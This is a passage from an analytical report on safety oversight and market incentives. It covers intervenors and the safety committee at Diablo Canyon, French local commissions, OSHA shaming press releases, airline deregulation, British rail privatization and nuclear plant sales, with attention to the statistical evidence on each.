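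In January 1994 the NRC's inspectors reported many maintenance problems at the plant. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (1994) asked the board to reopen the case and consider their report. PG&E (1994) replied that its saltwater cooling system worked and that the past conditions had little significance for safety. The board granted the longer licenses that November, but by the group's account PG&E had to correct several problems the group had pointed out, and a judge commended the group for raising them. The inspectors had supplied much of the evidence, and the intervenors made it harder for PG&E to leave the problems uncorrected.

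A later case shows that a victory in court may change little. In 2002 PG&E applied to store used fuel in dry casks outdoors, and opponents wanted the NRC to study what a terrorist attack on them would do. The board accepted only one of eight contentions, about whether PG&E, then bankrupt, could afford the project. The opponents appealed, expecting to spend about $100,000. In 2006 a federal court ordered the NRC to analyze the effects of an attack. NRC staff wrote an eight-page supplement that reached the same conclusion as before, and the commission kept some of the documents behind it secret. PG&E began loading casks in 2009, and in 2011 the court rejected the opponents' final challenge.

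The right to a hearing also covers only what the regulator is deciding. In 2022 Mothers for Peace and its allies warned a state senator that the NRC does not review earthquake safety when it renews a license, although a new California law was written on the assumption that it would. In a court brief, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2024) argued that the NRC had changed one reactor's license without public notice or a chance to request a hearing. The dispute was over tests for embrittlement, the weakening of a reactor's steel by radiation. If the NRC can make such changes without notice, outsiders may not know there is anything to object to.

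In July 2024 the licensing board refused the group a hearing on PG&E's application to run the plant for another 20 years (*Memorandum and Order (Denying Request for Hearing and Terminating Proceeding)*, 2024). The NRC renewed the licenses in April 2026. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Canyon Cleared to Operate Through 2045* (2026) quotes a Mothers for Peace representative who complained that the NRC had acted without test results on embrittlement. PG&E's chief nuclear officer said the renewal confirmed that the plant was safe.

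PG&E has some reason to discount Mothers for Peace's claims, because the group wants the plant closed and no repair would satisfy it. Intervenors can also want a plant kept open. GreenNUKE's *On 2 April 2026 The NRC Granted Permission for DCPP to Run* (2026) estimates that its writer spent over 30,000 hours in a decade campaigning to keep Diablo Canyon running, mostly as an intervenor before the state utilities commission. Intervention favors people with time and conviction, regardless of what they know about reactors.

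### A safety committee that customers pay for

A 1988 agreement tied PG&E's income from Diablo Canyon to the plant's output, which put the whole financial risk of the $5.5 billion plant on the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diablo Canyon Pact Calls for PG&E to Pay Full Cost* (1988). Mothers for Peace objected that PG&E would sacrifice safety to keep the reactors running. To address that danger, the agreement created the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, which has three members with experience in nuclear power.

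The committee examines the plant every year, can make extra visits, holds public meetings and recommends improvements. According to a background note by the California Public Utilities Commission, the committee is funded from PG&E's revenues, and therefore by its customers. The commission's *Resolution E-3152* set members' pay at about what PG&E paid others for similar work and allowed PG&E to audit the committee's books. The audit right protects customers from waste, but it also lets the company see how the committee overseeing it spends its money.

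Mothers for Peace called the committee a sham before it existed. The committee first met in May 1990, 17 months after the state approved the new payments, so the incentive to keep the plant running preceded the safeguard. In 1991 the group and its allies asked the California Public Utilities Commission to abolish the committee as ineffective. The commission refused and called the committee beneficial, although it was judging a body it had set up.

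The committee seems useful mainly because it provides access. Its members can ask questions inside the plant without first persuading a licensing board to admit a contention, and other people can speak at its meetings. In June 2024, less than two weeks before the licensing board refused a hearing, experts working for Mothers for Peace presented their concerns about earthquakes and embrittlement to the committee. But the committee can only make recommendations, and it can't reliably protect the people who talk to it. Neil Aiken, a senior control room supervisor, told the committee about safety problems in 1997. PG&E later put him on leave and fired him for "mental instability". According to the opponents' timeline, the Labor Department concluded in 2000 that the company had responded to his public complaints by maneuvering to have psychiatrists find him delusional.

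PG&E has rarely fought the cost of this kind of oversight openly, and a utility loses little by accepting a committee if it can pass the cost on to its customers. California also has a panel that reviews the plant's earthquake studies, and in 2015 the legislature made PG&E keep funding it. The Santa Barbara Independent's *State Funds Diablo Seismic Safety Panel* (2015) reported that company officials had expressed impatience with the panel in private emails but had not opposed the bill.

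### France's local information commissions

France relies less on lawsuits and more on permanent local bodies. In 1981 the government encouraged local councils to set up information commissions at large energy sites, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency required one for every major nuclear site. Local elected officials hold at least half the seats, and the others go to environmental groups, trade unions, and experts or business representatives. Each commission can hire its own experts, and the operator and the regulator must give it the information it needs. The 2006 law also lets anyone request information about radiation risks from the operator, whereas the American Freedom of Information Act applies only to federal agencies.

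At the Fessenheim plant in Alsace, the commission hired scientists critical of the industry to review the inspections that French reactors undergo every ten years. Critics had long worried about the thin concrete base under the reactors, and in 2011 the regulator let the first reactor continue only if the operator, Électricité de France (EDF), thickened the base. The regulator had its own experts, so nobody can say how much the commission contributed. EDF maintained that the plant was safe, and the government closed it in 2020 for political reasons, not at the regulator's demand.

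The French commissions can advise but can't order a change or stop a reactor. Their members include people who want to reassure the public as well as people who want to investigate. A mayor whose town depends on the plant for taxes and jobs may ask gentler questions than an activist, but EDF may find it harder to dismiss a criticism the mayor supports.

### What one press release did

These cases can't show how often an operator would have fixed a problem anyway. Much better evidence comes from ordinary American workplaces. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Local newspapers and trade magazines often covered the story.

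*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this threshold as something close to an experiment. A company fined $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so companies had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it. Johnson found that a press release about one company led other companies to follow the rules better and have fewer injuries.

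In his 2017 draft, Johnson compared later inspections of workplaces in the same sector as a fined company and within five kilometers of it. These workplaces averaged 0.45 fewer violations per inspection if the company's fine was just above the threshold for a press release than if it was just below. Offices did not always follow the press release policy, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. If the releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 / 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection. That is a 73 percent reduction from the average of 2.36 violations at workplaces near companies fined just below the threshold.

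Several checks support the result. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds or on companies in other sectors. Before 2009, crossing a $40,000 threshold changed nearby companies' behavior only in the two regions he studied that already used it. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 36 percent within 10 kilometers and 30 percent within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

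The finding on injuries is less certain. In the draft, crossing the threshold led to 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a serious accident nearby over three years, a 47 percent drop from an average of about 0.28. Dividing by 0.26 as before implies that each press release prevented 0.5 such accidents, more than would have happened without it. Injuries probably fell, but by less than this estimate.

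Johnson's published paper estimates that one press release has the same effect as 210 additional inspections. The draft estimated at least 40, which it called conservative because it left out workplaces farther away and those that OSHA never inspected. By either estimate, publicity looks far more efficient than inspections, partly because inspections were rare. In 2016 federal and state inspectors visited less than 1 percent of the workplaces they covered, so managers had little reason to fear an ordinary inspection. A press release would probably have much less effect on a nuclear plant with resident inspectors.

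Johnson found that publicity led to improvements only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken this effect.

### Delay, secrecy and the wrong worries

Opponents can impose substantial costs. In August 1984 a federal court blocked the full-power license for Diablo Canyon's first reactor for 75 days. At the $2.4 million a day that a reactor there later earned, the delay would have cost about $180 million, but the true loss was probably smaller because the reactor was not yet ready for commercial operation. The company's own mistakes held up the plant for much longer. After the discovery of the design error, the NRC suspended the low-power license for 29 months.

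Scrutiny can also make people more secretive. In 1993 the licensing board ordered the release of an industry report on Diablo Canyon to Mothers for Peace, and PG&E said it would appeal. INPO's worry that publicity would discourage candor is reasonable when an opponent's lawyer may quote the report. Regulators may also prefer to talk in private. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1985 that the NRC had circumvented the licensing process by discussing Diablo Canyon in four closed meetings. Some secrecy is justified, since a public list of weaknesses in a plant's defenses would also help attackers.

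Watchers may also concentrate on dramatic dangers and miss dull ones. In October 2009 workers at Diablo Canyon found that two switches had been in the wrong position for 18 months, which would have made it harder to respond to a severe loss of cooling water. Mothers for Peace was then in court over the risk of terrorism. The resident inspectors and the Safety Committee had apparently not noticed the switches either, so better-informed watchers can also miss dull dangers.

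Johnson's study suggests that publicity does not have to distract companies in this way. Nearby workplaces reduced violations that the press release did not mention at least as much as those it did. They also had significantly fewer of the most dangerous violations, so the improvement was not limited to minor ones.

### Who can make the operator respond

| Watcher | Source of information | What the watcher can do |
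|---|---|---|
| Intervenor in a licensing case | Public filings and documents from the other parties | Force a ruling on the objections that the board admits |
| Diablo Canyon's Safety Committee | Its own visits to the plant | Recommend |
| French local commission | The operator, the regulator and hired experts | Advise |
| Workers who read an OSHA press release | Official inspection findings | Demand safer conditions, if their union is strong |

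Access seems to achieve little unless somebody has to respond to what the watchers find. In the two clearest successes, the 1994 licensing case and the OSHA press releases, a specific finding reached people who could impose consequences for ignoring it. The Safety Committee has better access than an intervenor, but it needs the NRC, the state or the newspapers to take up its advice. A watcher also needs money or expertise that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill. ZamEk did well without an expert because the dispute was about maintenance, and the company's own witnesses could give her the facts. A dispute about embrittlement, however, requires a specialist.

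In both successes, official inspectors had done much of the investigating. Publicity can make an inspection more effective, but neighbors and newspapers can rarely replace the inspectors. If the NRC's inspectors write fewer critical reports after the changes ordered in 2025, groups like Mothers for Peace will have less evidence to bring to a hearing.

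## Airline safety before and after deregulation

American airlines allow a comparison that the Berkeley group could not make, between an industry before and after it lost protection from competition. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. An airline that spent heavily on maintenance had little reason to fear being undercut by a rival, because the Board controlled the rival's fares too.

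Congress ended this arrangement with the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, which placed "maximum reliance" on competition. At first an airline could charge up to 5 percent more than a standard fare, or as little as half, without the Board's approval, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The Board closed at the end of 1984. But the Act did not change safety regulation, as the Library of Congress (2022) points out. The FAA continued to certify pilots, enforce safety rules and run air traffic control. Congress declared that deregulation should not reduce safety and told the Secretary of Transportation to report every year on whether it had.

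Airline deregulation tests what happens when an industry loses one outside support, protection from competition, but keeps another, its safety regulator. It can't show how airlines would behave in a competitive market with no safety law.

Safety rules and enforcement also changed. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (1980), the first of the yearly reports, describes how the agency prepared for deregulation. The agency rewrote the rules for small commuter airlines in a little over 13 months, ordered closer surveillance of them, and sought larger fines, including $500,000 that American Airlines paid. If competition harmed safety, these measures may have hidden part of the harm.

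### What the trend predicted

Flying became much safer after 1978. The statisticians Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that a passenger on a domestic jet flight had a 1 in 2.5 million chance of dying in 1971–78 and a 1 in 7.4 million chance in 1979–86. The rate of all accidents, fatal or not, was 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. *Fear of Flying?* (1991), a research review by the economist Nancy Rose, reports both findings.

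But flying had been getting safer for decades, as airlines replaced propeller planes with jets and engineers improved radar and landing aids. The useful comparison is with the accident rate that the old trend would have produced. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, estimated it with the equation

ln(accident rate) = *a* + *b* × year + *d* × *D*,

where *D* is 0 before deregulation and 1 after it, so that *d* measures any shift away from the trend. She found that accidents per departure fell by about 6.4 percent a year. At that pace the rate drops by nearly half in ten years whatever Congress does, which accounts for most of the 54 percent. The estimate of *d* was slightly favorable to deregulation, but too small to distinguish from chance. When she added data up to 1990, she again found no significant shift, although accident rates in the last four years were a little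 above the trend.

Data over a longer period are less reassuring. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, fitted a trend to the years 1960–78 and extended it to 1996. Accidents per departure stopped falling in about 1980 and ended up far above the trend. Deaths per passenger-mile kept falling along the trend until a run of bad crashes in 1994–96, but part of that decline came from longer flights. Most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so a longer flight spreads roughly the same risk over more miles.

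The comparison also depends on the starting year. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4 percent a year in the 1950s but by 8.2 percent a year in the 1970s, so a pre-deregulation trend line that begins in 1960 is steeper than one that begins in 1955, and later progress looks weaker against it.

Savage does not blame deregulation for the leveling off. Jets had produced a large improvement that airlines could make only once, and in 1996 the same Boeing 727s and DC-9s were still the backbone of the domestic fleet. A critic would have to argue that regulated airlines would have had better technology by then, which Savage finds speculative because the old jets were good designs and cheap fuel gave airlines little reason to replace them. His argument is reasonable, but it means that the national trend can't show whether deregulation slowed progress on safety, because nobody knows how fast technology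 would have improved under regulation.

### Profits and later accidents

Comparing airlines with one another in the same year avoids much of this problem, because they all have access to the same technology. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. Because a crash can itself reduce profits, using the previous year's margin avoided mistaking an effect of the crash for a cause. Rose also adjusted for the year, flight length, the airline's experience, the share of flights abroad, and flying in Alaska.

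Rose found that a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The association was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it became larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. That comparison helps rule out the possibility that well-managed airlines are simply both more profitable and safer.

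The effect seemed to depend on an airline's size. Among airlines with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same improvement in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. Among the six largest, including American, Delta and United, Rose found no clear effect. Her accident data were too limited to prove that the groups differed, so she turned to incidents, which are about thirty times as common. Incidents are hazardous events that don't end in death, serious injury or substantial damage. In 1981–86 each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at the small airlines, but higher profits went with more reported incidents at the largest.

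Rose suggests that the FAA may watch large airlines more closely than small ones, and that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. A small airline would then have more freedom to cut safety spending and more need to do so. This fits the idea that regulators and slack can partly substitute for each other.

The economist Devra Golbe had found no such link in 1986. She compared 11 of the large, long-established domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

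Two features of the studies explain most of the disagreement. Golbe studied only large airlines, for which Rose later also found little effect. Accidents are also rare, so a small sample is unlikely to reveal a modest effect. Rose's sample contained about 980 accidents, and she estimated an effect of 7.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of accidents, so with a tenth as many it would be about 13 points, and a study would usually miss a real effect of this size.

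Incidents are more common than accidents, but counts of them depend on reporting. Rose estimated that international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many incidents as comparable domestic ones, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Careful airlines may also report more of their mistakes, which could explain why the richest large airlines seemed to have more incidents. This makes the result for small airlines more convincing, because if struggling airlines hid their incidents, the true link between low profits and danger would be stronger than the one she found.

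Another objection, from Savage, is that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation, so the link may reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy safer jets sooner. He notes that several well-known airlines were in serious financial trouble in the early 1980s, yet those were some of the safest years on record. When Rose split her data into the ten years before deregulation and the ten after, the estimated effect had the same sign in both periods, but neither estimate was precise enough to be conclusive.

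A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to Brigham Young University. Each 10 percent deviation from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. One possible reason is that a manager who has almost reached a target has the most to gain from a small cut in safety spending. If so, an airline's losses alone are a poor guide to its accident risk.

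None of these studies measures competition directly. Rose says her finding is not an argument for or against deregulation, because such an argument would also require an estimate of how deregulation affected profits.

### Fewer overhauls

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found from the maintenance records of Pratt & Whitney jet engines that airlines ran them significantly longer between major overhauls after deregulation, allowing for other influences. The engines did not shut down in flight any more often. Kennet concluded that airlines had responded to competition by timing overhauls better, and perhaps by doing better work during each one.

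A companion study, Kennet's *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance* (1994), tested whether airlines acted as if they weighed the cost of an overhaul against the risk of engine failure. A model based on that assumption fitted 42 engine histories after deregulation but not before. Before deregulation, airlines may have been wasting money on overhauls that did nothing for safety, as defenders of deregulation suspected.

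They may also have been paying for a margin that seldom mattered. Kennet's evidence can't fully separate these explanations, because in-flight shutdowns are rare and he studied only 42 engines. For broader evidence, the economists Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn compared the causes of accidents in 1970–78 and 1979–85. They found that the rate of accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, more than the overall accident rate. If airlines had been skimping badly on maintenance, these accidents should have become a larger share of the total.

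Pilots were less confident. In a 1986 survey by their union, 10 percent said they were frequently pressed to fly when equipment required by the rules was not working, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. About half thought their planes had too many overdue repairs. The union had its own reasons to dislike deregulation, but a general grievance would not explain why pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say deregulation had harmed safety.

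### New airlines and smaller planes

Deregulation also brought in new airlines. Barnett and Higgins found that in 1979–86 a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. But the new airlines' higher rate comes from three crashes, each at a different airline, and the other 16 had no passenger deaths.

Studies that count all accidents do not find that new airlines were less safe than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones in 1982–85 and found no sign that the new ones were less safe, and weak evidence that they spent relatively more on maintenance. William Evans, using data on 105 airlines, estimated that new airlines had less than half as many accidents per departure, perhaps because the FAA watched newly certified airlines closely.

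The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World Airlines had two accidents on very few scheduled flights, and some researchers counted it as new although it had flown charters before 1978. Most of those researchers also included Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California since 1948.

Later newcomers had worse safety records. Savage found that new jet airlines had 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in 1991–95, compared with 5.05 at established ones. His new airlines included ValuJet, one of whose DC-9s caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami in 1996. Federal auditors also found more incidents and enforcement actions at jet airlines less than five years old.

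In many small towns, commuter airlines with propeller planes replaced the jets. In 1979–85 commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, against 0.38 on the big airlines. According to Rose's review, this comparison overstates the danger because the larger commuter airlines, which usually took over the routes, had a rate of 0.67 and their flights made fewer stops. Counting whole trips, the risk was still 45 percent higher on the commuters, at 0.87 per million against 0.60 on the jets.

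Commuter airlines also became safer, and their death rate more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85, after the FAA tightened pilot training and maintenance rules. Savage attributes more of the improvement to bigger turboprop planes, which airlines bought because deregulation brought them more passengers. Competition and stricter rules arrived together, and nobody has separated their effects.

Savage combined these findings in a rough estimate of how deregulation changed the number of deaths each year:

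| Source of the change | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Commuter planes replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| People flying instead of driving | −205 to −307 |

The effect in the last line is much larger than the others because driving is far more dangerous than flying, and lower fares drew people out of their cars. This is a strong argument for deregulation as a policy, but it does not show whether competition makes an airline less careful. On that question, the first three lines suggest a small harm, mostly because traffic shifted to riskier operators.

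### Competition while the inspectors remained

Passengers probably did little to keep airlines careful. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that before deregulation, demand barely fell after a fatal crash. From 1978 to 1985, an airline that had a fatal crash lost perhaps 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, and the estimate was barely statistically significant. Rose cautions that travelers may reasonably ignore a single crash, since even a safe airline can have one. Insurers and pilots had stronger reasons to watch an airline, and the FAA could ground it.

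FAA oversight weakened after deregulation. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The agency admitted that certifying new airlines had left routine inspection "mostly" undone. It did not begin major audits until 1984, and these led to large fines for well-known airlines.

Savage thinks the country may have been lucky that crashes did not increase in those years, so their absence may not show that airlines needed less oversight than people feared. He suggests that trouble could have come late because an airline that cuts its training budget still has the crews it trained, and the planes and spare parts it bought, in better years. These take years to run down, so accident counts from the early 1980s partly reflect what airlines had spent while regulation still protected them.

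Price competition seems to have done little measurable harm to safety at large airlines while safety law bound all carriers, but the danger seems to have been greater at small, new or financially weak ones. This is a better result for competition than one would expect from the theory of outside supports, though reviews of other transport industries are needed to show whether it is typical. The result covers only airlines, and the Boeing 737 MAX later raised harder questions about the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers. The result also depends on safety law that was already half a century old when price competition began.

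## Safety after rail privatization and electricity restructuring

Airline deregulation changed prices and routes, but each airline still flew its own planes and was responsible for maintaining them. Britain went further with its railways in the 1990s, breaking up a single organization and selling the parts. Soon afterwards, several American states exposed about half the country's nuclear reactors to market prices. The effect on safety is harder to judge for reactors than for railways, because the worst reactor accidents are very rare.

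### Breaking up British Rail

Until 1994 one public company, British Rail, owned the track and signals, ran the trains, and employed the engineers who maintained them. The government then divided it into about 100 organizations, according to Andrew Evans's *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007). A new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals and hired private contractors to inspect and repair the track. The government sold Railtrack's shares in May 1996. Other companies won franchises to run passenger trains.

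Under British Rail, a senior manager could settle disputes between the people who ran the trains and the people who maintained the track. After privatization, separate companies settled these disputes by contract. Train operators paid Railtrack to use the track. If a signal failure delayed a train, Railtrack compensated the operator, and if a broken-down train blocked the line, its operator paid compensation. Railtrack also had to negotiate with the operators when it wanted to close a line for repairs.

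Penalties for delay gave Railtrack a reason to keep its signals working, but they also made it expensive to close or slow a busy line, while a cracked rail incurred no penalty until it broke. In Rasmussen's terms, the contracts increased cost pressure without providing any counterpressure toward safety.

That push had to come from the Railway Inspectorate, the government's safety regulator, which had about 35 staff in the 1980s and 71 when privatization began. At first it shared the job with Railtrack, which approved the safety plans of train operators that were also its customers. By 2000 the government had decided that a commercial company should not approve these plans, according to the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), also by Evans.

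### Evans's comparison

Evans estimated how many accidents British Rail would have had if it had continued. Its accident rates had been falling for decades, so he fitted a trend to the number of accidents of each type per train-kilometer (one train traveling one kilometer) and extended the trends to 2003. Rose had used much the same method for the airlines.

| Type of accident | Yearly fall in rate under British Rail | Expected after privatization | Actual | Standard error of the difference |
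|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train | 3.6% | 319 | 209 | 26 |
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | 55 |

The privatized railway had fewer accidents of every type than the trend predicted. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be chance, so only the first and last rows show a clear improvement. The comparison is very weak for fatal train crashes, because the result is compatible with as many as 8 more than the 11 the trend predicted over ten years.

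Train crashes killed 59 people, compared with about 40 expected. The excess was due to a single collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London in 1999, which killed 31 people after a train passed a red signal. Evans sees no specific link between that accident and privatization, since British Rail would have been running the same trains. He concludes that there is no evidence that privatization made the railway less safe, but he does not claim that it made the railway safer, because accident rates may have fallen for other reasons.

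### Hatfield

On October 17, 2000, a rail shattered under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Repeated pressure from passing wheels had cracked the rail, and the people responsible for the track knew about the damage. An article from the Evatt Foundation, an Australian research body with ties to the labor movement, reports that the rail was due to be replaced a month after the crash. It would probably have been replaced much sooner if Railtrack and the engineers had been able to agree on a time during the busy summer.

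Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, later told a committee of MPs that "there is a conflict between performance and safety" and admitted that engineers' role was too marginal. Many of British Rail's track engineers had gone to the contractors. Railtrack therefore relied mainly on other companies' reports about the condition of its rails, and had few people who could tell whether a report was wrong or a repair was urgent. The head of the company that ran the derailed train blamed management "somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor".

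After the crash, Railtrack did not know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed speed limits at hundreds of places, and trains ran late for months. The cost of repairs and compensation helped ruin the company. In October 2001 the government withheld further subsidy and Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency. A year later Network Rail, a company without shareholders that reinvests any surplus in the railway, took over the track. It soon ended the maintenance contracts and brought the work in-house. Since 2014 official statisticians have counted it as part of the public sector.

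### How the statistics and the case can both be right

The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that the Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield accidents would not have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible, though nobody can prove it. But he points out that if British Rail had survived, it might have had other accidents that the privatized railway avoided.

Suppose the trend predicted 11 fatal crashes, but privatization caused three and prevented five, so the railway had nine. An investigator who traced one of the three extra crashes to the contracts would be right, and so would a statistician who reported no increase. Investigators can't study the five crashes that didn't happen, so case studies of crashes make a change look worse than it was.

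The statistics are also biased because they include the effects of the response to Hatfield. Railtrack slowed its trains in the months after the crash, and the Railway Inspectorate grew from 108 staff in March 2000 to 186 two years later. Rails also wear out slowly, so in the first years after 1994 trains were running on track that British Rail had maintained. Evans's figures therefore show the combined effect of privatization and the corrections that followed, and can't show what would have happened if Railtrack had carried on as before.

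The Hatfield crash is good evidence that separating a track's owner from the people who understand the track can leave a known defect in place, though it isn't a good guide to how often this happened. The statistics make it unlikely that the railway as a whole became much more dangerous, but they provide little information about crashes like Hatfield.

The later record under Network Rail is very good. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans 2020) reports twelve consecutive calendar years without a fatal train collision, derailment or overrun by the end of 2019, and an estimated frequency of about one such accident every six years. The run ended in August 2020, when a derailment in Scotland killed three people. Some or all of the improvement may be due to a new system that automatically brakes trains at red signals, which was introduced in the same period, rather than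 to the change of owner. Britain had had about four fatal accidents a decade from trains passing red signals, and had none in the decade after Ladbroke Grove. Neglect still contributed to a fatal accident under Network Rail in 2007, when its own staff missed an inspection of a set of points at Grayrigg in northern England and a train derailed there, killing a passenger.

### Railways that regulation had impoverished

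Pollitt and Smith (2001) calculated in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of British Rail* that the break-up had also brought major efficiency gains and lower prices for consumers. Finances also affect safety, as they did on the American freight railroads.

American railroads were always privately owned, but until 1980 federal regulators controlled their prices and which traffic they could refuse. Trucks still took much of their business. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, attributes the worsening accident record of the 1960s to railroads in financial difficulty, which stopped investing in their track just as heavier freight cars arrived, so broken rails derailed more trains.

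Deaths among staff, trespassers and people at level crossings fell after Congress freed most railroad prices in 1980. Savage credits both the railroads' better finances and the federal safety regulator, which had gained stronger powers and made sure the railroads spent some of the money on track. Federal funds for level crossings also helped. The case is evidence against the simple claim that deregulation harms safety. It fits the idea that slack protects safety, because the old price controls had used up the railroads' slack.

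Japan privatized its national railway in 1987. Evans applied the same method there and found slightly fewer train accidents than the earlier trend predicted, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Selling the reactors

American nuclear plants traditionally belonged to regulated utilities like PG&E. If a reactor broke down, the utility could usually pass much of the cost of replacement power on to its customers. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. These companies, often called merchant generators, sell their power at wholesale market prices.

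Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared the performance of reactors before, during and after these changes and found that output rose by about 10 percent, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down. NBER's summary of the same research, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (2011), which is based on 40 years of records for individual reactors, gives the gain as 10 percentage points. That fits the extra 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year better, since 10 points from about 50 reactors is roughly that amount, and it means that each reactor ran for about 36 more days a year. In an earlier version, Davis and Wolfram (2011) valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

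The new owners were also larger and more specialized, and by 2012 three companies controlled a third of American nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram attribute the gain to deregulation and consolidation together, so some of it may have come from experienced managers running many reactors.

The economist Catherine Hausman then asked whether the extra output had reduced safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold plants with the change at the unsold ones. In an invented example, unplanned shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold plants and from 0.9 to 0.6 at unsold plants. The sold plants improve by 0.5 and the unsold plants by 0.3, so the remaining 0.2 is attributed to the sale. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. Hausman adjusted for differences in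 technology and size to make that more likely.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and their workers received less radiation. She calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are rare. The fall in radiation may also reflect the shorter shutdowns, since workers receive most of their dose while a reactor is closed for refueling and repairs.

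Hausman (2014) offers lost profit as the explanation in a summary of the research. Nuclear plants cost much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with, so they earned large operating profits while running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the market price is $40 above the cost of producing each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs the owner almost $1 million. A regulated utility would have borne less of that loss, and so had less reason to prevent breakdowns. PG&E's 1988 agreement on Diablo Canyon had similarly tied the utility's income to the plant's output.

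A day lost to an inspection costs a plant's owner as much as a day lost to a breakdown, so the market rewards precautions that keep a plant running and penalizes those that require a shutdown. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, FirstEnergy wanted to put off an inspection until the next planned shutdown while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

Hausman does not argue that the market can replace a regulator. Limited liability means that an owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, and she thinks owners' fear of shutdowns depends heavily on a regulator that can order them. She also warns that an owner may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, since it has no future profits to protect. This became a practical concern because, according to the nuclear energy blog Nuke Power Talk (2017), the early closure of some plants was a major effect of deregulation.

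The improvement itself is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated Hausman's analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with her data and methods. The estimated effect of a sale became much smaller and less statistically significant, and when they left out 2008 and 2009 it was indistinguishable from zero. Their result weakens the claim that market prices made reactors safer, but it is not evidence that they made reactors more dangerous, as critics had feared.

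### The meltdown that nobody can count

None of these studies measures the risk of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. A clean record is even weaker evidence here than it was for aircraft carrier landings, because there are far fewer trials. A fleet of 100 reactors takes 20 years to accumulate 2,000 reactor-years. If no core melts occur in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000 reactor-years, or 15 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence.

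Suppose that the risk was 1 in 10,000 a year before the reactors changed hands and doubled to 2 in 10,000 afterwards. The chance of getting through 2,000 reactor-years without a melt would be

e^(−0.2) ≈ 82 percent at the old rate, and

e^(−0.4) ≈ 67 percent at the doubled rate.

A clean record is likely whether or not the rate of core melts has doubled, so it hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. To rule out the doubled rate, the owners would need about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt, which would take fifty reactors 300 years.

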